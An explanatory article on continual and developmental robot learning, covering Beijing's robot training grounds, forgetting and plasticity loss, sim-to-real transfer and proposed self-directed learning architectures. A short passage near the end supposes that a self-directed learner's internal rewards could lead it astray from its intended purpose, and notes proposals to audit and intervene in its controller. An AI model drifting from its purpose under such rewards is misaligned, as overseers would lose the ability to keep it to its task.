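China had more than 70 robot training grounds in use at the end of June 2026 and another 46 under construction or planned, according to an incomplete count by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology that Chen cites. Robots at these sites mostly imitate people, and the recordings become labelled data for training models. Kris De Asis, a senior researcher at Openmind, objects that the resulting behaviour is then frozen and loaded onto a robot that no longer learns.

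Sutton considers learning from human examples "not powerful enough", according to Taiyuan News's *Robots Go to “Kindergarten”* (2026), and wants robots to learn online without such examples. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), by Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, had already proposed agents that learn from ordinary experience, without special training sets. These agents would treat every moment alike, with no training period after which learning ends. Sutton has quoted Turing's proposal for a child machine in a speech, and thinks hardly anyone has tried it, mainly because robots were too fragile to get enough real experience.

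The programme shares much with developmental robotics, but staff at the kindergarten set the goals instead of requiring the robots to choose their own. A robot receives a penalty for falling and a reward for movements that bring it closer to the goal. Chen reports that a robot can also reward itself out of curiosity when its surroundings give no immediate feedback. That would be closer to Oudeyer's approach, but the team has not published a result from it.

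### A spider-like robot that learned in 40 minutes

The only learning result the team has reported comes from a small spider-like robot. De Asis told China Economic Net that it learned to walk forward on real hardware in "maybe 40 minutes", with no prior training and a reward only for moving ahead. According to Zhang, this robot was at the kindergarten, but the China Economic Net report does not give a location. De Asis called it a very specific case and said it was unclear how long a more capable robot would need to learn general skills. A humanoid also has to manage its balance, energy use and temperature.

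Robots had already learned to walk this quickly in the real world. The table compares the Beijing result with three earlier experiments on four-legged robots, from *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2019), *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) and *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022).

| Experiment | What the robot learned | Practice on the real robot |
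|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | To walk | About 2 hours |
| DayDreamer | To roll off its back, stand up and walk | About 1 hour |
| A Walk in the Park | To walk | About 20 minutes |
| Beijing's spider-like robot | To move forward | About 40 minutes |

The times are not a ranking, because the robots' bodies and tasks differ. A spider-like body is probably harder to tip over than a dog-like one, and the DayDreamer robot also had to learn to get up. But the comparison shows that 40 minutes is not a breakthrough in speed. The Beijing project's new claim is that robots can keep learning for months or years, which a 40-minute run cannot test.

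### Keeping old skills

A robot that goes on learning can lose what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) demonstrated it in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* by training a small network on 17 sums that involved adding one, such as 4 + 1, until it knew them all. They then trained it on 17 sums that involved adding two. The network learned these easily, but a single pass through them badly disrupted its answers to the first set.

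A robot with just two weights shows why this happens. Suppose it uses a "floor" weight everywhere to set how hard it pushes off, and adds a "carpet" weight only when it is on carpet. The right push is 4 on carpet and 1 on a bare floor.

| Training | Floor weight | Carpet weight | Push on carpet | Push on bare floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carpet only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
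| Then bare floor only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Both mixed together | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

On carpet, the program increases both weights equally. On the bare floor, it corrects only the floor weight, which makes its push on carpet wrong. Weights of 1 and 3 would suit both surfaces, but nothing steers the program toward them once it stops practising on carpet.

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to store old experience and mix it with the new, but the store grows over the robot's life and takes increasing computing time to rehearse. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues instead slowed changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. This protects old skills but limits how much the network can change to learn new ones. SAIL's tree reduced forgetting because each lesson changed only the part of the tree it reached.

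### When a network stops learning

Continual learning has a second problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for a long time on changing data gradually gets worse at learning anything new. This can happen even when the network no longer has to perform its old tasks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Sutton, tested for it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained a network to tell apart pairs of ImageNet categories, one pair after another. They measured its accuracy only on the current pair, so forgetting could not explain a decline. In a 2023 version of the paper, they report that accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only simple distinctions.

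In another test, the group gave a larger network five categories of small images and added five more at a time until it had 100, keeping all the earlier images in the training data. At first, this network did better than one trained from scratch on the same categories, because it could build on what it had learned. After about 40 categories the advantage began to disappear, and by 100 the network was 5 percentage points less accurate than the one trained from scratch. This result is a problem for developmental robotics, which expects early learning to make later learning easier.

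One cause is that some of the network's units stop responding. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. If training changes the weights so that the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then make no difference to the output, so backpropagation never adjusts them. The group also found that weights tended to grow very large and that units became less varied in what they represented.

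### Resetting little-used units

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. For each unit, the program keeps a running estimate of usefulness, u:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × S.

Here h is the unit's current output and S is the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. If a unit outputs 0.5 through weights of 0.2 and −0.4, its current contribution is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An old estimate of 0.2 would rise to 0.201.

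The program resets a low-scoring unit by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network is doing. A new unit would score zero and be the first to be reset again, so the program protects it for a set number of updates. Replacements are rare. In the test with 100 categories, the rate was 1 in 100,000 per update, or about one replacement every 200 updates for a layer of 512 units.

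With these resets, the network continued to learn new pairs well and lost little or none of its ability in the test with 100 categories. The group also tried a simulated four-legged robot, changing the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement learning method did well at first and then got much worse, but it continued to work when the researchers combined resets with a rule that kept the weights small.

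Later work suggests that the choice of what to reset matters. *Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) found that resetting individual weights worked better than resetting whole units in small networks and in networks that use layer normalization, a common step that rescales the activity in each layer. In larger networks without layer normalization, both methods worked equally well. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that loss of plasticity has several independent causes, and that layer normalization combined with a penalty on large weights prevented it in many tests without any resets. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the problem is real, but weaker evidence that random resets are the only cure.

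None of these three studies used a physical robot, and the Beijing robots may not have practised long enough to show whether the remedies work on one. If a robot makes 20 decisions a second, 40 minutes of practice is 48,000 steps. The simulated robot walked for 2 million steps before its floor first changed, which would take a real robot nearly 28 hours at that rate.

Physical Intelligence largely avoids both problems by restarting from its general model after each round of practice. This works when engineers can retrain a robot between jobs, but it isn't the continuous learning that Sutton wants.

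### The case for simulation

Simulation can provide far more practice than a real robot gets. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once on one graphics processor. The shared controller learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about 20. The researchers then transferred it to a real robot, so the thousands of falls during training happened in simulation.

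Suppose a computer simulates 4,000 robots for 20 minutes, each at the speed of a real one. Together they get 80,000 minutes of practice, or about 1,333 hours. The kindergarten's 15 robots would need almost 18 days to get as much practice at five hours a day each. A faster computer can finish the simulation sooner, but it can't speed up the real robots' practice, because physics limits how quickly they can fall and get up.

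The simulated time doesn't include the work of building an accurate simulator, and a controller can fail on the real machine if the simulator's values for friction or motor strength are wrong. Engineers deal with this by varying such properties during training. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) also trained a second network in simulation to estimate the current conditions from the robot's recent movements. On a real four-legged robot, the system adjusted to new ground or an extra load within a fraction of a second, without changing its weights.

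This weakens one of De Asis's main arguments for continual learning. De Asis suggests that a factory arm whose joints have loosened with wear could relearn a reliable movement instead of waiting for an engineer to restore its original precision. But a frozen controller could also cope with loose joints if its training had included enough versions of them. The arm would need to learn while working only if it wore in a way that nobody had thought to simulate.

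### The case for practice on real machines

Learning on the real robot has a clearer advantage where simulators are poor, as they often are with soft or fragile objects. De Asis points out that a camera shows that a robot is gripping an egg too tightly only once it is too late. A touch sensor could detect this earlier. A robot that handles real eggs and tofu learns from their actual physics, so nobody has to model it, and the robot can collect some of the touch data that Brooks says are missing.

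Learning on real machines breaks hardware. "If it can't make a mistake, then it can't learn," De Asis told reporters, and a robot that breaks after a few falls can't make many mistakes. Some of the project's first milestones therefore involve building robots that can survive a fall. When their touch or temperature sensors detect danger, the robots use protective reflexes that engineers wrote in advance. People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026) lists longer running times and robots that charge themselves as the first phase's other aims. These steps are necessary, but they make much of the early work ordinary engineering rather than learning.

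Safety is harder to judge when a robot keeps learning in someone's home. Engineers can thoroughly test a frozen controller before sale, but a robot that continues to change its own weights may later behave in ways those tests never covered. Fixed reflexes and force limits would help, though they would have to work with every behaviour the robot might learn.

Robots can learn faster by sharing what they learn. *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) proposed pooling the experience of many robots, because learning every skill from a single robot's experience could take far too long. De Asis similarly argues that a robot could be allowed the years a baby needs to master grasping, since its skills can then be copied to others. But copying works best between identical machines, and what an arm learns about its own worn joints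 could cause errors in an arm with new ones. Hou Guangdong, who leads research at Tashan, hopes to transfer the method of learning between different bodies, so that each robot can work out the details for its own.

Real and simulated practice can also work together. The DayDreamer robot learned a model of what its movements would do and practised inside it, which is partly why an hour of real time was enough. In *Legged Robots That Keep on Learning* (2022), Smith, Kew and colleagues trained a robot in simulation, then let it continue learning on real surfaces, including grass and memory foam. It could stand up by itself after a fall, so people didn't have to keep resetting it. Zhang expects the kindergarten's approach to complement simulation and imitation for now, rather than replace them.

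## A 2026 design joining observation, action and self-direction

Staff at the Beijing kindergarten object that a robot trained on recordings stops learning once engineers load the finished model. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make the same complaint about AI models in general, writing that they learn "essentially nothing" once people start to use them. Dupoux is a cognitive scientist, LeCun and Malik are computer scientists, and all three worked on the paper at Meta. They propose a machine, which they have not built, that would learn by watching and by acting, and switch between the two by itself.

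They attribute this to people outside the model doing the work that a child does alone. Engineers collect and clean the data, write an objective for each stage of training and decide the order of the stages. A language model, for example, first learns to predict text and then has a separate stage of reinforcement learning based on people's judgements. A toddler with a new toy might handle it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or stop and imagine what to do with it, without anyone planning the order of these activities.

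New cases keep arising that no dataset contains, so people have to collect more data and adapt the model again. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge recent methods that adapt a model while it is in use, but consider them minor variations on a rigid system, because children learn a whole language during what engineers would call deployment.

### Learning by watching and learning by acting

System A learns from observation, usually by self-supervised learning. A procedure splits each piece of raw data into an input, x_in, and a target, x_tar. Training then looks for the network weights, θ, that

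minimise the average of L(f(x_in; θ), x_tar).

Here f is the network, and the loss L measures how far the network's output is from the target. If the data are videos of a toy car, the input might be one second of film and the target might be the next frame. Infants seem to learn from observation when they specialise in human faces. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart, but by nine months they have lost much of this ability.

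System A can learn from very large amounts of data, but people have to supply the data and the procedure that splits them. It cannot select what to observe next, and it has difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences because it learns only by observation.

System B learns from action, as in reinforcement learning. A policy, π, chooses an action, a, in each state of the world, s. Training changes the policy to

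maximise the average of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ).

The sum runs over the steps of an attempt (t = 0, 1, 2 and so on), and r is the reward at each step. The discount factor, γ, is less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 3 adds 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so a robot scores higher if it opens a toy box sooner. System B can find solutions that nobody has shown it, but it needs many attempts and a well-defined reward.

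Each system could make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can reduce a camera image to a short description, which leaves System B with fewer situations to learn about. System A can also predict the result of an action, so System B can plan instead of trying everything. Errors in System A's predictions can serve as an intrinsic reward. System B can point the eyes at whatever System A predicts badly, and even when it pursues a different goal, its actions give System A data to learn from. The DayDreamer robot already combined the two systems by practising inside a learned model of its own movements, but engineers had decided how the systems would fit together.

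### A controller for the learner

System M makes these decisions instead of the engineers. It receives a few summary signals and responds by opening or closing connections between System A, System B and a memory of past events. It can also turn learning on or off in either system and set that system's targets or rewards. It does not process images or motor commands itself.

Some signals, such as prediction error, confidence or the rate of improvement, come from the learning process. Others, such as pain or low energy, come from the body, or from events that matter to the species, such as a direct gaze. The learning progress that guided Sony's robot dog would be one signal among many.

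Suppose a robot finds a box with a lever that opens the lid. The three systems could deal with it like this.

| What happens | Signal to System M | What System M arranges |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sees the box for the first time | High prediction error | System B handles the box while System A learns how it looks and moves |
| The lid stays shut after many pushes | Predictions have stopped improving | System B pauses and System A watches a child who has a similar box |
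| The child looks at the robot and presses the lever | Direct gaze | System A learns that pressing the lever opens the lid |
| The robot tries to copy the child | Low confidence in its own movements | System A predicts which movements might work, and System B practises them for a reward when the lid opens |
| The battery runs low | Low energy | The cameras and motors switch off, and both systems learn from stored attempts |

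Copying the child is difficult because the robot sees the movement from outside and has a different body. It has to work out which of its own movements would have the same effect. Engineers now avoid this problem by steering the robot's arms remotely, but then a person has to record demonstrations of new skills. Dupoux and colleagues think a robot that combined the two systems more flexibly could learn from videos of people without these recordings.

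The design would fix System M's rules before the robot's "birth", in a table that determines when to explore, plan or act. Its designers admit that this may seem extreme, because people learn new ways of learning at school. But they argue that fixed rules can still allow new kinds of learning, for example by sending whatever a trusted teacher points at to System A.

### Evolution as an outer loop

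Such a machine is hard to start because its parts depend on one another. System A needs data from System B's actions, System B needs System A's description of the world, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Animals are born with a nervous system that already works well enough to begin learning. Dupoux and colleagues propose using a two-level optimisation to produce a similar starting point.

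The inner loop is one lifetime of learning. A set of numbers, φ, plays the part of genes and determines the starting systems A₀ and B₀ as well as M. The robot then learns step by step:

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env).

Env is the environment, and M stays the same throughout. The outer loop compares lifetimes and looks for the φ that

minimises Score(A₀ … A_K, B₀ … B_K),

where K is the last step of the robot's life and a lower score is better.

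Turing expected experimenters to try one child machine after another. In the 2026 design, a computer would do this for them. The outer loop would find the developmental program, which an engineer wrote in the 2001 recipe. People would design only the environments and the score, but they would still have a great deal of influence because the score determines which lives count as successful.

The main difficulty is the amount of computing required. The outer loop would need millions of simulated lifetimes, because each lifetime gives it only one data point, and each lifetime would include millions of learning examples. If a lifetime took one hour to simulate, a million of them would take 114 years on one machine or about six weeks on a thousand. Current methods for two-level problems like this also scale badly to large networks. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple surroundings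 and gradually making them more varied and less predictable, so that the three systems can evolve together.

Another obstacle is the simulator, which has to run faster than real time and still offer realistic sights, objects and, ideally, teachers. A machine that decides what to learn may also be harder to keep to its intended purpose. Its internal rewards could lead it astray, as addiction does in people, and users might trust it too much because it behaves like a living thing. If some of its signals work like pain or fear, people would have to ask whether it has moral status. Dupoux and colleagues suggest auditing System M and keeping the ability to intervene in it. They call their design a "tentative blueprint" and think fully autonomous systems able to learn across many areas are probably decades away.

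### How to test for self-direction

Dupoux and colleagues propose testing each system separately and then the whole machine. A test of System M might measure how efficiently it switches between ways of learning when its surroundings change. Tests of the whole machine would compare it with people, for example by counting the attempts it needs to learn a new video game or the hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

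In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) objects that these tests measure how fast a system learns but not whether it directs its own learning. The score would not show which system had chosen what to practise, as with the two robots that opened a drawer equally well. Kalaitzidis recommends comparing a system with versions whose learning people control, and interrupting its feedback to see whether learning gets worse.

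These additions would be useful to anyone who claims that a machine directs its own learning. Kalaitzidis also points out that System M cannot revise its own rules, which limits its autonomy. The further claim that System B learns only from stored experience is less convincing, because reinforcement learning can also update a policy while the robot is acting.

Published attempts to build the design cover only parts of it. Ganguli (2026), in *TFGN*, describes a language model with an added controller that regulates its learning using signals from the network's own computation. The controller reduced forgetting by a further 81% as the model trained on three kinds of text in turn. Ganguli presents this as a working version of Systems A and M, but the model only reads text and has no System B. Ganguli has not published the full mechanism, so the result is hard for others to check. *Biological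 Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the idea of System M to a component that monitors software agents. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun has left Meta to build "world models" at a startup called AMI. Such models would supply the predictions that System A is meant to make.

### Play directed by a pretrained model

Other researchers have built working systems that combine a pretrained model with one or two developmental ideas. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) let a robot play before giving it any tasks. Their system, RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), controls the robot through short programs written by a large language model. Each round of play has four steps.

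1. The language model looks at the scene and the robot's record so far, and proposes several things to try.
2. A formula picks one of them.
3. The system writes a program for it, runs it, checks each step and retries if it fails.
4. The system saves useful parts of successful programs in a library of skills, and lessons from failures in a separate memory.

The formula multiplies novelty by learnability. Novelty is highest for combinations of object and skill that the robot has rarely tried. Learnability is

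4r(1 − r),

where r is a cautious estimate of how often the necessary skills succeed. It peaks at 1 when r = 0.5 and falls to 0 for skills that always or never work. In one round, the robot could choose between these options, all equally novel.

| Proposed activity | r | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Lift a tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Put a cloth in a drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

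The robot chose the tissue box and failed four times because it gripped the box off-centre. The system then drafted a new skill for centring the grip. In another round, the robot learned to slide a shoe towards itself, and five rounds later it used the same skill on a loudspeaker.

Unlike learning progress, this formula does not measure whether the robot is improving. A task at which the robot succeeded half the time by chance would get the highest learnability score, although the task's novelty would fall with each attempt.

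Zhang and colleagues tested the skills on 60 new tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of the LIBERO benchmark. RATs succeeded in 43.8% of trials, compared with 23.2% for a simpler program-writing agent with no experience of play. Much of this gain came from the planning and checking that RATs also does during the test. A separate comparison measured how much play added.

| Practice before the test | Simpler agent | Full RATs system |
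|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| 50 rounds of random play | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| 50 rounds of curious play | 32.3% | 44.3% |

Curious play therefore added about eight or nine percentage points, and random play added very little. Play also used computing time, so the group gave the simpler agent a similar amount of extra time for retries during the test. Its success rate rose only to 26.0%, so practising in advance was a better use of computing time.

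The skills sometimes made performance worse. In a second simulator, MolmoSpaces, the simpler agent became much better at closing things after play, but its success rate at picking things up fell from 23% to 14%. Skills learned in MolmoSpaces helped a real robot swap two cubes or close a drawer, raising its successes from 2 to 15 out of 60. In a different real-world test, using skills learned in LIBERO-PRO, successes rose from 24 to 31 out of 80, which could be due to chance.

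RATs keeps the developmental ideas of choosing what to practise and building new skills from old ones, but it starts above an infant's level. In the MolmoSpaces run, the robot began with 13 ready-made commands, including ones that found objects in an image and planned a grasp. All the learning went into the library and the failure memory, while the language model's weights stayed fixed. The group froze the library before the test. Unlike a child, the system could also build a new simulated scene in LIBERO to suit the activity it had chosen.

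### Turning human purposes into drives

*From Language to Drives* describes a hybrid in which a person supplies the purpose and the robot must find out how to achieve it. One language model discusses a vague request with the person until they agree on what it means. Another divides the purpose into "missions", each weighted by importance. A third writes a formula for each mission, called a drive, which equals zero when the mission is complete and increases the further the robot is from completing it.

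Suppose a person wants the red apple on the right side of a table, where the horizontal position, x, is greater than 0.5. The drive is

max(0, 0.5 − x).

If the apple is at 0.2, the drive is 0.3. The drive falls as the apple moves right, reaching zero at 0.5. The robot's motivational system rewards reductions in the drive, and the robot learns which actions cause them. A separate drive for holding the apple rises again once the robot puts the apple down, so the program gives later missions more weight.

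The researchers wrote 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three tasks. Conversation made the system's interpretation much more accurate. A picture of the desired result mainly saved time, cutting the average number of exchanges from 4.5 to 3. The drives were less reliable for complicated tasks, and 6 of the 15 for stacking cylinders by size were invalid. Unclear requests also tended to produce different drives each time, which a robot could use as a sign to ask another question.

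In a final test, a robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. It usually succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum possible. The test compared it with a robot that only sought novelty and had no information about what the person wanted. The result therefore shows that the drives work, but not that they work better than other ways of instructing a robot.

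The researchers chose this arrangement because they worry that a large model in direct control of a robot would bypass curiosity, the discovery of goals and gradual learning. They want the model to inform the robot's motivation without replacing it. This preserves learning through action, but the apple formula closely resembles a reward an engineer might write for a single task. The main difference is that a language model writes it on request, after the robot is in use. Oudeyer's robots, by contrast, had an intrinsic reward that did not depend on what anyone wanted them to do.

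### Does a robot still need a childhood?

One objection to both hybrids is that a pretrained model already contains much of what a child spends years learning. *Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots built on such models, explains that pretraining on text, images and video provides general knowledge of everyday activities and of objects, their uses and their usual locations. Vision-language-action models have used this knowledge, together with demonstrations, to tidy unfamiliar homes without any period of play.

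One reply is that knowing how drawers open is different from being able to open one with a particular gripper. The results from RATs support this. The simpler agent used the same language model before and after play, so its general knowledge did not change, yet practised skills raised its success rate by nine points. Pretraining may also help less with an unfamiliar body. *Agentic Robotics* notes that tests of transfer between robots have used machines that were in the training or fine-tuning data, so they do not show what would happen with a new one.

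The objection is much stronger against the idea that a robot should begin with almost no knowledge, which few developmental roboticists need to defend. *Physical AI* treats infancy as a source of useful mechanisms, such as calibrating one's own body and reusing skills, rather than as a timetable for robots to follow. Much as Ciria and Lara proposed, a pretrained model could also do part of the work that Dupoux and colleagues assign to the outer loop, avoiding some of the computation needed to simulate millions of lifetimes.

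Fifty rounds of play are more like a short training course than a childhood, and people could also choose what the robot practises. Zhang and colleagues showed that the robot's choices were better than random ones, but did not compare them with 50 activities chosen by an expert.
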